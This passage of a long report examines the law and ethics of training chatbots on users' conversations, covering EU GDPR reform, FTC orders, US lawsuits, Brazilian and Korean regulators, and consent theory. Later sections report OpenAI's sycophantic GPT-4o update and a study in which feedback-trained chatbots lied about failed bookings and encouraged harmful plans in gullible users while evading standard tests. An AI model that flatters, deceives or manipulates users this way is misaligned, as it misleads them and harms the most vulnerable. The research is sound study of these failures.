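| | GDPR now | Commission's Article 88c | Council's Article 88bis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interest for AI training | Possible but contested | Expressly recognised | Expressly recognised |
| Balance against people's rights | Required | Required | Required |
| Right to object | Company can refuse on compelling grounds | Unconditional | The existing right under Article 21 |
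| Sensitive data | Banned unless an exception applies | New exception where removal isn't feasible | New exception for incidental leftovers |

Under the Council's exception, companies could not deliberately collect sensitive data for training, and would have to delete any they found. If deletion were technically impossible, they would have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

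Whether this exception would cover Irene's messages depends on what "incidental" means. The company didn't set out to collect her symptoms, but it could expect people to tell a chatbot about them. Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* describes an earlier draft in which the exception did not cover data collected through prompts. If the final law includes that limit, the present ban would still apply to what users type about their health. Without that limit, companies could argue that such details unavoidably end up in the data when they train on chats.

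Article 88bis is not yet law. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and can negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission only after that. Parliament's two lead negotiators disagree about the package and, according to Ströbele Romero, have more than 1,500 amendments to consider.

### "Digital expropriation" or legal certainty?

The harshest criticism comes from noyb, the Vienna-based privacy group led by the lawyer Max Schrems. In noyb's *AI* (2026), he calls the Council's position a "digital expropriation of Europeans". The group argues that the article would make almost any use of personal data lawful in the context of AI, including old chats and data about people who were never the company's customers. It also considers the safeguards empty, because the Council mostly refers to duties and rights that companies must already respect.

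The claim that such processing would be automatically lawful is too strong if, as Cornelißen reports, companies must still balance their interests against people's rights. Noyb's criticism of the safeguards is better supported, because the Commission had proposed an unconditional right to object, while the Council refers back to Article 21, under which a company can sometimes refuse. The Council would extend the Article 21 right to AI processing on any legal basis, but this would make little difference to Irene, who already has it when a company relies on legitimate interest.

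A subtler worry is that the article would influence how regulators weigh a company's interests against a user's. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement from Europe's teachers' unions on the September draft, warns that the article could create a presumption that AI development has great social value. A regulator might still weigh Irene's interests, but would start from a law that specifically recognized the company's interest.

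Supporters want companies to have clear rules. The Council of the EU explained in a note to the member states that the Commission's article was meant to clarify when a company could rely on legitimate interest for AI. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Irish minister Thomas Byrne said the wider package would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation". Aura Salla, one of Parliament's two negotiators, argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data.

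The case for certainty is reasonable, because regulators have disagreed about who should investigate, and the Italian case took three years from the Garante's first order without producing an answer on legal basis. A small developer is less able than Meta to bear that uncertainty. But if companies must still pass the same three-step test, recognising their interest would settle only the easiest step and leave the harder disputes about necessity and what users expect.

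The economic argument is also awkward because the companies with the most data are American, and Noyb expects them to gain most from the change. Salla would prefer European data to stay with European companies, and wants to raise the issue in trade talks so that American firms at least have to pay for the data. Neither a trade agreement nor a stronger European AI industry would show that users had agreed to have their conversations used.

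Accounts of Germany's position appear to conflict. Noyb says the Council approved the AI provision with Germany's support, but Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Most likely, Germany supported looser rules for AI but rejected the package as a whole, so its vote was not a vote for requiring consent. Noyb's *KI* (2026) had described German demands to weaken people's rights against AI companies even further. According to Rudl, Germany also wanted an assessment of the package's effects, and Cornelißen adds that it thought the text protected trade secrets too weakly.

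### Lawful without anyone's agreement

If a company removes personal details from a conversation about recipes, gives clear notice and offers an easy way to object, it could have a sound legal basis for training on the conversation even if the user never saw the notice. The company would be claiming that its use of the data is justified without her permission.

Relying on legitimate interests is more candid than treating a setting the user never changed as agreement. It also means the company must defend its reasons and precautions instead of pointing to something the user clicked. But the company makes the first assessment itself and has a stake in the result, and a regulator may examine that assessment only years later, if at all.

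A company that relies on legitimate interest therefore shouldn't tell Irene that she "chose" to contribute merely because she left a setting alone. If Article 88bis becomes law, it could settle part of the argument about whether companies may train on Europeans' conversations, but it wouldn't mean that users had volunteered them.

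## What have regulators and courts outside Europe required?

The largest chatbot companies are American, and the United States has no general law like the GDPR that requires a legal basis for using personal data. The main federal check is the Federal Trade Commission's power under Section 5 of the FTC Act to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something important. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

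Neither test generally requires consent. If a company truthfully tells users that it trains on their chats by default, and does only what it described, the FTC would struggle to call that deceptive, even if Irene never read the explanation. This gives companies an incentive to promise little, because promising strict privacy carries more legal risk.

Disclosing a use of data in the fine print doesn't always protect a company. In 2023 the FTC accused Ring, Amazon's home-camera business, of letting employees and contractors watch customers' private videos, partly to train algorithms. Ring's terms had mentioned using recordings to improve and develop its products, but the FTC considered that inadequate notice and alleged that Ring had never obtained consent. Ring settled for $5.8 million. A chatbot company that disclosed human review of chats only as "improving our services" might face a similar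 complaint.

### Changing the terms after the conversation

Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading courses, promised on its website not to sell, rent or lend customers' personal information without their explicit consent, and never to share information about children under 13. In April 2003 it began renting customers' names, addresses and phone numbers to marketers, along with the age ranges and gender of their children. Two months later it rewrote its privacy policy to permit this. It didn't contact existing customers, and it kept renting out information it had collected under the old policy.

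The FTC charged Gateway with deception for breaking its promises and for failing to announce its policy change. It also called applying the new policy to old data an unfair practice. Howard Beales, who ran the agency's consumer protection bureau, said, "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played." The unfairness charge matters most for AI companies because they can't answer it by showing that their new policy is accurate.

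The FTC's final order, *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp* (2004), barred the company from applying a material change in its privacy policy to information it already held unless the customer opted in. Gateway also gave up the $4,608 it had earned from renting out customers' information. But it settled without admitting that it had broken the law, so no court ruled on the FTC's theory, and the order bound only Gateway.

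In February 2024 FTC staff applied the same reasoning to AI, warning that a company might act unfairly or deceptively if it began using customers' data for AI training and told them only through "a surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms. VentureBeat said the warning came late, since Google had already updated its policy in July 2023.

The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2024) advised clients that retroactive material changes require affirmative consent. That is a sensible rule for a cautious company, but it goes further than the FTC's warning, which said only that secretive changes "may be" unlawful. The warning also appeared in a staff blog post, which isn't a binding regulation.

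### One new message in an old chat

Anthropic announced its new terms in a 2025 pop-up, which was much more open than Gateway's silent rewrite, and applied them only to new or resumed chats. Under the Gateway principle, a user has little to complain about with a new chat, because she writes it after the terms have changed.

A resumed chat is harder to classify. Suppose Irene wrote 40 messages about her health in March, when the company's policy was to train on chats only if users opted in. In October, after clicking through the pop-up with the switch still on, she reopens the chat and types "feeling better now, thanks". If the company trains on the entire conversation, it applies its October policy to messages it collected under its March policy.

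The company could argue that it told Irene about resumed chats and that she could have started a new chat. This is a serious defence to a charge of unfairness, which requires harm that people can't reasonably avoid. The FTC would also have to show that the harm was substantial. In Gateway's case, it pointed to unwanted direct mail (FTC, 2004), but the harm from training on a chat is less obvious.

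However, the Gateway order required an opt-in for old data, and a switch that is already on looks more like an opt-out. Some recent FTC orders address this explicitly. Under the agency's 2023 order against GoodRx, a prescription-discount company, agreement obtained through an interface that impairs people's choices does not count as consent. A company could avoid the dispute by training only on messages users wrote after the change.

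### Destroying what the data built

The FTC has sometimes made companies delete the models they built with wrongly obtained data. Between July 2018 and April 2019, Everalbum, which ran the photo storage app Ever, told users that it would apply facial recognition to their pictures only if they turned the feature on. According to the FTC, Everalbum offered that choice only to users in three American states and the EU. For everyone else the feature was on, and they couldn't turn it off.

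Everalbum also combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets to develop facial recognition technology, which it used in services it sold to businesses. It had promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but it kept them.

The settlement, announced in January 2021, required Everalbum to delete those photos, along with the facial data of users who hadn't expressly agreed to its use. It also had to delete any facial recognition models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos. In a statement quoted by the World Privacy Forum, Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". He complained that the agency had let earlier offenders keep algorithms that owed much of their value to improperly obtained data.

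The case against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, was about a lack of consent. Its subsidiary Kurbo offered a weight-loss app for children as young as eight, and collected their names, birth dates, weight and records of what they ate. COPPA, a federal children's privacy law, requires such online services to notify parents and get their consent before collecting personal information from children under 13.

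Kurbo told children under 13 to sign up through a parent. But the FTC alleged that the sign-up process encouraged them to say they were older, and that hundreds of users later changed their birth dates to show they were under 13 and kept their access. Parents who signed up on the website saw the notice about data collection only if they clicked on a link buried among others. In March 2022 a court approved a settlement in which the companies paid $1.5 million. They also had to delete the data they had collected without proper consent, unless parents now agreed to let them keep it, and destroy any algorithms derived from it.

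Of these cases, the one closest to chatbots involved Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. In 2023 the FTC and the Justice Department accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings indefinitely and ignoring parents' requests to delete them. An FTC official quoted by the Justice Department said the law doesn't let companies keep such data forever "and certainly not to train their algorithms". Amazon agreed to pay $25 million.

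The Alexa order mainly restricts future use of data. The FTC says that once customers tell Amazon to delete voice or location data, the company can't use it to create or improve any data product. A similar rule for chatbots would keep deleted conversations out of future training but leave existing models as they are.

### Could a regulator order a chatbot destroyed?

Everalbum could delete its facial recognition models and still store people's photos. A chatbot company that had to delete its main model would lose its product, and millions of people would lose the service. The Kurbo order covered models developed "in whole or in part" with the children's data. Applied literally to a chatbot, that wording could require the deletion of a model trained on 10 trillion tokens because 500 of them, or one in 20 billion, came from Irene's conversation.

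A regulator is unlikely to go that far over one conversation, but it might if a company had trained on the chats of a million people who had opted out. Developers can't reliably remove the effect of particular chats from a finished model, so the company would need to retrain it. How much training it had to repeat would depend on how it had used the chats. Preference training comes late in development, so a company that had kept an earlier version could return to it and repeat the later stages without the disputed ratings. If the chats had gone into pretraining, the company might have to start over.

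Deletion orders can also come too late. Everalbum stopped using the disputed photos in 2019 and settled in 2021. A chatbot company might replace a model several times in two years, so an order to delete only the original would have almost no effect on the company. The order would also need to cover later models trained on the same data, and perhaps those trained on the original model's answers.

For these reasons, a regulator would probably do better to order the company to delete the data and any reward model trained on it, and to keep both out of future models. The threat of losing a current model could still be a useful deterrent, because a fine of a few million dollars is small for a company with billions in revenue.

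### What California gives a chatbot user

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives residents several rights over their personal information, but no general right to stop the company that collected the data from training on it.

| Right | What Irene could do | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Ask for the personal information the company holds about her | The company needn't tell her which models it trained on her chats |
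| Deletion | Have the company delete information it collected from her | There are exceptions, and the effect on trained models is unclear |
| Opting out of sale or sharing | Stop the company from selling her data or sharing it for targeted advertising | A company that trains its own model hasn't sold anything |
| Limiting sensitive data | Restrict some uses of details about her health | The company may still use them to "improve, upgrade, or enhance" its service |

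A 2024 amendment clarified that personal information can exist inside AI systems that are able to output it. This helps someone whose phone number a chatbot repeats, but it does little for Irene if her thumbs-down only made a model less likely to mention pharmacists, because nothing the model produces would identify her.

Under the CCPA, neither accepting broad terms of use nor agreeing through a dark pattern counts as consent. But the law requires consent in only a few situations. One of these, under the implementing regulations, is when a company uses data for a purpose people wouldn't reasonably expect. A regulator could argue that hardly anyone expects a thumbs-down to override an opt-out. Irene couldn't bring that case herself, because the CCPA lets individuals sue only over certain data breaches.

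California's training-data transparency law, AB 2013, has applied since January 2026. Developers of generative AI must post a high-level summary of the datasets they used, including where the data came from, whether it contains personal information, when they collected it and whether they are still collecting it. As with the summaries the EU requires, Irene could learn from this that a model was trained on users' chats, but not whether hers were among them. Developers don't have to explain how reactions affect a model's behaviour, and the law gives users no right to refuse.

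Washington State comes closer to requiring consent to train on a conversation like Irene's. Its My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, bars companies from processing consumers' health data without consent unless the processing is needed to provide something the consumer requested. Answering Irene's question fits that exception, but training next year's model on her symptoms doesn't obviously fit. Under the Act, accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent, and consumers can sue over violations.

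### Do click-through terms count in court?

American courts usually enforce online terms if the company displayed them conspicuously and the user did something that clearly signalled agreement. In August 2026 a California judge found that xAI hadn't met the first requirement, because neither the sign-up screen nor the chat screen of its chatbot, Grok, gave reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms. xAI therefore couldn't use those terms to move a user's privacy case to Texas, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*.

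In October, another judge reached a similar conclusion about the sign-up page in a dispute over subscription charges, described in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026). Neither ruling concerned training. But if a user isn't bound by a clause about where to sue because she had no proper notice of the terms, the company will struggle to claim that she consented to training under those same terms. The company can fix this for new users with a more prominent notice, though they may still not read it.

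Even if the terms are binding, they may not cover the practice in dispute. In *Calhoun v. Google*, a 2024 case about data collected through the Chrome browser, a federal appeals court held that judges must ask whether a reasonable user reading the terms would think she was agreeing to that practice. Judges should not assume that this user has a lawyer's skill at reconciling one document with another. This could be a problem for a company that announces an opt-out in its settings but explains the exception for ratings on a help page.

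Companies continue to rely on their terms. According to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026), OpenAI argued that a ChatGPT user, by accepting its terms of use and privacy policy, had consented to having her prompts disclosed to third parties. Judges can be receptive to such arguments. Law360's *Meta 'Voiceprint' Privacy Suit Turns On Use Terms, Judge Says* reports that the judge in a case about whether Meta unlawfully captures Facebook users' voiceprints said the company's terms would be "controlling", although he had not yet ruled.

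Jurors may have less patience with a company that collects data after someone has said no. In September 2025 a federal jury in San Francisco awarded about $425 million against Google for collecting data on people's app use after they had turned off a tracking setting. Google argued that it had disclosed the practice, and said it would appeal. The case wasn't about AI training, but a user who opts out of training and later loses that protection by pressing thumbs-down could make a similar complaint.

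None of these rulings decides whether click-through terms authorise training on chatbot conversations. Some newer cases come closer. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users sued OpenAI in September 2026, alleging that outside companies had reviewed millions of conversations without users' consent.

*OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes a case filed on 13 October over training itself. A parent in Hawaii is suing on behalf of two children, aged 12 and 16, and seeks to represent children across the country. She alleges that OpenAI trained its models on children's health details, photos and voice recordings, and that its terms are void for minors under California law. According to the complaint, a child can open an account by giving a name, claiming to be at least 13 and clicking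 "Continue". No court has ruled on these allegations. If the parent wins, OpenAI could lose its claim that many teenagers consented, but the court would not have to decide whether clicking "Continue" counts as consent for adults.

Users who sue over training also have trouble showing what a company did with their data. In January 2025 a LinkedIn customer sued, alleging that the company had used private messages to train AI, but dropped the case within days, after the company showed that it hadn't. In July 2026 a judge dismissed a case accusing Google of tracking people's emails, chats and video calls through Gemini. Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now* reports that the plaintiffs hadn't been specific enough about what data Google had accessed or what harm they might suffer, though the judge let them try again. Irene would have the same trouble, because only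 the company knows whether it trained on her conversation.

People whose words reach an AI company through somebody else may have a better claim than people who write to it directly. In February 2025 a federal judge allowed a case to proceed against Google over software that listened to calls to other companies' customer-service lines. At that stage it was enough that Google could have used the calls to train its AI, whether or not it had. The case relied on California's wiretapping law, which is aimed mainly at outsiders who listen in. That law helps Irene less because she is writing to the chatbot company itself.

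### What is the FTC asking now?

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, to provide information about their chatbots. Most of its questions concerned children's safety, but it also asked how the companies use or share personal information from conversations. It issued the orders under its power to conduct general studies that don't have a specific law-enforcement purpose.

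The demands the FTC sent to Anthropic and OpenAI on 14 October 2026 are more serious, because they are part of an investigation that could lead to litigation. Each runs to more than 50 pages. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) cites a source who said the agency wanted marketing materials, documents detailing the companies' privacy policies, and records of security incidents and safeguards. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas but declined to comment further, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

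The press accounts don't mention training on users' chats. The investigation followed incidents in which AI models broke into other organisations' systems, and the FTC may want the privacy policies mainly to check whether the companies protected data as promised. But asking for marketing materials alongside privacy policies is a normal way to look for deception, and it could reveal a difference between what a company told users about training and what it did. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported that on 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

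### Brazil stops Meta's training for two months

Brazil has a data protection law similar to the GDPR, and its regulator, the ANPD, acted much faster than the FTC usually does. In June 2024 Meta introduced a privacy policy that let it train AI on Brazilians' public posts. On 2 July the ANPD suspended that use and threatened a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for each day Meta disobeyed. The regulator objected that Meta had relied on legitimate interest without adequate grounds, told users too little, made opting out needlessly difficult and failed to protect children's data.

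The ANPD lifted the suspension on 30 August, within two months of imposing it, after Meta agreed to notify users by email and in its apps, simplify the objection form and exclude data from under-18s' accounts for the time being. Adults still had to object if they didn't want Meta to train on their posts.

### South Korea and the messages behind Lee Luda

South Korea's privacy regulator has dealt with a company's use of private conversations to build a chatbot. Scatter Lab ran Science of Love, an app that analyzed people's romantic relationships using KakaoTalk messages they submitted. The company used about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 users of this and another app to develop Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. It withdrew Lee Luda in January 2021, within weeks of its launch, after the chatbot made hateful remarks and users complained that it revealed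 personal details.

Scatter Lab's privacy policy had mentioned developing new services, and users accepted the policy by logging in. In April 2021 the regulator held that this wasn't valid consent, because people who wanted advice about a relationship couldn't have expected the company to use their messages to build Lee Luda. It fined the company 103.3 million won, then about $93,000. In 2025 a court in Seoul ordered Scatter Lab to pay damages to some of the users who had sued. The messages also included the words of partners who had never used the apps, much as Irene's chats mention her son-in-law's drinking.

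South Korea's privacy regulator has been more accepting of chatbot companies that train on what people type to the chatbot itself. After reviewing the main AI services in 2024, it recommended that companies tell users clearly that human reviewers might read their messages. In February 2025 it had the Chinese company DeepSeek suspend new downloads of its app in the country. It also found that DeepSeek trained on users' prompts without letting them opt out. DeepSeek added an opt-out, and downloads resumed in April.

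## Can users' agreement make a model's values legitimate?

Even if an AI company has valid consent from Irene and every other user whose conversations it trains on, it still has to decide how firmly its next model tells people to ring a pharmacist, and that decision still affects Tomas.

The company might answer that its users made that decision. They agreed to the training and showed which answers they liked, and the model now does what most of them wanted. Political philosophers have argued for more than three centuries about whether agreement of this kind can give anyone authority.

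### Locke's traveller and Hume's ship

The English philosopher John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* that people are naturally free and equal, so nobody can come under another's political power "without his own consent". Once each person has agreed to form a community, the majority may decide for everyone. Locke thought a community that needed everyone's agreement for each decision would collapse almost at once.

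On this account, a majority can bind only people who have already agreed to be bound by majorities. Locke adds that a group may form a community without asking outsiders because doing so "injures not the freedom of the rest". Irene agreed to let the company use her data, but not to accept whatever most raters prefer. Tomas agreed to neither, and the training affects him if it changes the advice he gets.

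Few people have ever formally agreed to be governed, so Locke relied on tacit consent. He thought people consent to a country's government by owning land there, lodging there or traveling on its roads. Chatbot companies similarly rely on tacit consent when their contracts treat continued use as acceptance of new terms.

David Hume attacked this idea in his essay *Of the Original Contract* (1748). He argued that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives on each day's wages cannot freely choose to leave his country. Hume wrote that we might as well say a man who was "carried on board while asleep" freely accepts the captain's authority by staying on the ship, although he would drown if he left it. Hume also pointed out that most people think they owe allegiance because of where they were born, so it is absurd to infer from their behaviour that they chose it.

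The ship comparison is a weak objection to a chatbot company's claim that its users consent, because Irene was awake when she signed up and can leave by closing the app. Hume's point about belief is harder to answer. Most users probably assume that the company decides how its chatbot talks. If it never occurs to Irene that coming back on Friday could count as approving of how the model talks about medicines, then coming back doesn't express approval.

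### What silence would have to mean

Silence can be real consent in the right setting. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, imagines a chairman who tells his board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, so the members have agreed to come on Tuesday. Simmons sets five conditions for silence to count as consent. The table applies them to Anthropic's 2025 pop-up about training and to the resulting model's behaviour.

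| Condition | Training on the user's chats | How the model treats everyone |
|---|---|---|
| She knows that the situation calls for her consent | Met if she noticed the switch | Not met, because nobody asked |
| She has a reasonable time to object and knows how | Met, with about six weeks and a switch | Not met |
| She knows when the time runs out | Met, because there was a deadline | Not met |
| Objecting is reasonably easy | Met | Doubtful, since she can complain but has no procedure for objecting |
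| Objecting won't cost her dearly | Met | Met |

A user who saw the data-sharing setting and left it on may have consented to the use of her data, but she has not expressed a view on the model's values.

Simmons also distinguishes acts that express consent from acts that only suggest a person would have consented if asked. Irene's daily visits might suggest that she would approve of the chatbot's medical advice, but the company never asked her, so it would be guessing her answer.

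A company could prefer a looser definition of consent than Simmons's, which requires people to consent deliberately. The philosopher Joseph Raz thought this too strict. *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent* gives his example of a park with a notice saying that everyone who enters must follow certain rules. Visitors usually go in to enjoy themselves, without thinking about taking on an obligation. For Raz, a person consents if she believes her act will change what others may do and expects them to understand it that way. This definition helps the company with users who have read its terms and carry on, but not with the model's values, because hardly anyone who asks a chatbot about dizziness believes she is giving the company a say over other people's medical advice.

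Even if a user did believe it, Locke's own argument would limit what their agreement could authorize. He held that people can't place themselves under a ruler's absolute power, because they don't have that much power over their own lives and can't give away power they don't have. Irene has no authority over how anyone advises Tomas, so she can't give the company that authority.

### A company that can't command anyone

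Locke, Hume and Simmons asked why people must obey a government. Tomas has no duty to obey a chatbot, and the company can't fine him for ignoring it. A company that only offers advice needs much less authority than a state that can imprison people. Leaving is also easier. Hume's peasant would have to abandon his home and his trade, while most chatbot users could switch to a competitor today.

But the freedom to leave protects Tomas only if he can tell that something is wrong. He would have to know that an earlier model would have given a warning his answer lacked. The company also learns very little when a customer leaves, because someone who quits over careless medical advice looks the same in its figures as someone who quits over the price. And some people never chose the chatbot. If Tomas's clinic used one to answer patients' messages, he would get its advice without having signed up for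 anything.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, suggests that legitimacy may not be a concern for less powerful AI, but that systems which make national or international decisions may need people's active endorsement. A consumer chatbot falls between the two. It has no authority over anyone, but a change in its manner can reach millions of people within a day. Requiring each person's consent to that change, as Locke would for a new government, would be too demanding. But a company with that much reach should be able to offer more justification than users' freedom to leave.

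### Liking an answer and endorsing a rule

Feedback doesn't reliably show what users value, so the company can't simply make that claim instead of claiming consent. Irene's thumbs-down shows that she disliked being told on Thursday evening to ring a pharmacist. If someone asked her on Sunday whether chatbots should tell patients to check before they skip a dose, she might well say yes, thinking of her daughter. She would be sincere both times, but the company has only her rating, which shows how one answer suited her and not how she thinks a chatbot should treat people.

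Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, doubts that the preferences people reveal through their behaviour have any authority over what AI should do. People sometimes prefer what harms them, because they are uninformed or addicted. They also have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious. People who have had few opportunities may have learned to want less than they deserve. Behaviour also doesn't show what people would want in situations they rarely meet, such as emergencies, where a model's conduct may matter most. Gabriel's more basic objection is that people can be morally mistaken, so no amount of data about their choices can settle what is right.

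Emotional support makes the problem worse. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve people's well-being, argues that training on approval can teach a model to confuse sympathy with agreement. It cites reports of chatbots that kept affirming frightened users' delusions when they should have suggested ordinary explanations. A user who gives a kind reply a thumbs-up may appreciate the kindness without wanting the chatbot to confirm all her fears.

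Still, feedback is evidence about values. If thousands of people mark down answers that lecture them, the company has learned that people dislike being lectured, and it should take that seriously. Similarly, a good doctor notices which of her explanations annoy patients, but she doesn't assume their annoyance determines what she should tell them.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI knew that something had gone wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

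OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its longer account, three days later, described several changes that had each looked like an improvement, including better use of memory, fresher data and the extra reward from users' ratings. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment, so nobody outside the company can say how much the ratings contributed. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought that including thumbs-up data at all was "risky".

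Before the model's release, a small group of users had also tried it in a live test and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy at that stage. OpenAI chose to trust the users, and later called this "the wrong call". It promised that concerns about a model's behaviour could in future block a release even when live tests looked good.

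OpenAI withdrew this model even though users' ratings had helped to train it and the users who tested it liked it. Hardly anyone thinks that OpenAI wronged those users by withdrawing it. This suggests that users' approval can't authorise a model's behaviour, since a company could hardly hope for stronger approval than this model had.

OpenAI was also watching users' reactions over that weekend, so users may have helped to get the model withdrawn. If so, they had given two conflicting verdicts, and OpenAI chose between them. The company wrote that interpreting feedback correctly is "ultimately our responsibility". That seems right, so any authority OpenAI had to decide came from somewhere other than the feedback.

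### Do people prefer to be flattered?

Later evidence is more mixed than this episode, which could suggest that people simply reward flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large collections of human preferences. They used an AI grader to judge how strongly each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one.

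| Collection | Who judged | All claims | Invalid claims about morality or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers imagining themselves as the user | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public comparing chatbots | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement was weak overall, and it was often strongest where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people don't generally teach models to flatter. However, people in Chatbot Arena clearly favoured responses that endorsed their mistaken moral claims, and that collection most resembles ordinary thumbs ratings because real users vote on answers to their own questions.

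The collections differ in their participants, questions and instructions, so the comparison can't show which of these made the difference. But it makes it harder to treat "what users value" as a fact that a company merely records. The company chooses how to ask, and one way of asking would train a model to agree with mistaken moral claims, while another would train it slightly towards objecting to them.

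### Pleasing the people who are easily swayed

A model can also win approval by treating different users differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one task, customers asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool was broken. Customers disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see it, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had gone through.

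In another task, the chatbot acted as a therapist to simulated users who badly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. At first, the researchers made all the users reward encouragement, and within a few rounds of training the chatbot was encouraging them. Then they made only 2 percent of users respond this way, and gave those users backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist. The chatbot learned to recognise these users and encourage their harmful plans, while still giving sensible advice to everyone else.

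The researchers tried to prevent this. Mixing in ordinary safety training data did little to help, even when it made up three-quarters of the total. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This worked better in some tasks, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about the ticket and instead talked customers out of their trips. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often detected no change in the manipulative models.

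No real person took part, and Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to be exploitable. A commercial developer would also combine users' ratings with other rewards. The experiments therefore show that training on ratings can produce this behaviour, but not how often it does. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found a milder effect. Across 14 models, putting a profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Nobody had trained those models on that user's ratings, so the cause is different, but the result suggests that how much models agree depends on whom they are addressing.

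Almost all users in the therapy experiment approved of the model's answers, which is a problem for anyone who treats approval as a mandate. Most users liked the good advice they got, while the remaining 2 percent liked getting the encouragement they wanted. A company that counted thumbs-up ratings would see nearly unanimous support for a model that was harming its most vulnerable users. Paid raters offer some protection, since a model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer and can't tailor it to that person's weaknesses.

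### Who gets counted?

Consumer feedback also leaves out large parts of the population a model affects. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) starts from the stakeholder population, its term for everyone an AI system will affect. People who opt out are missing from the feedback unless they rate an answer, and most business customers are missing by default. People who rarely use the chatbot contribute very little, and those who never use it contribute nothing, although they may depend on a relative who follows its advice.

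These gaps can exaggerate a majority's lead or even turn a minority into a majority. Suppose that 560 of 1,000 users want cautious medical answers and 440 want brief ones. Suppose also that 40 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second opt out of training, and that among those who remain, people who prefer brevity rate answers three times as often.

| | For caution | For brevity | Share for brevity |
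|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 560 | 440 | 44% |
| Users who allow training | 336 | 396 | 54% |
| Ratings the company receives | 336 | 1,188 | 78% |

The opt-outs alone reverse the result. If everyone who allows training compares the two kinds of answer once, the Bradley–Terry formula scores brief answers about 0.16 points above cautious ones. With all 1,000 users, it would have scored brief answers 0.24 points below. The reward model still accurately represents the people who supplied the data. If a tenth of the brevity group opts out, the majority flips to brief answers once about 29 percent of the cautious group opts out.

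The figures are invented, but a company couldn't tell from its training data whether its own users behave this way, because the data leaves out the people who withheld their conversations. It could give more weight to the cautious users who remain, as pollsters do with groups that rarely answer the phone, but only if it knew from some other source how many cautious users were missing.

### Counting votes fairly

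Social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences into a collective decision, offers a different basis for authority. On this view, a model's values are legitimate if the right people had a say and their opinions were combined by a fair rule. Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing a representative group, as for a citizens' assembly, or letting the people affected elect representatives. A jury could then rank several answers to the same question, and the developer would combine the rankings by a rule it had chosen openly.

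Companies that use reward models already have a rule for combining people's preferences, though they rarely describe it as one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that, under ideal conditions, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting method in which each voter gives an option one point for every option she ranks below it. The method tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate.

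Other reasonable methods can give different results. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 people rank three options, which here could be three ways of answering Irene.

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

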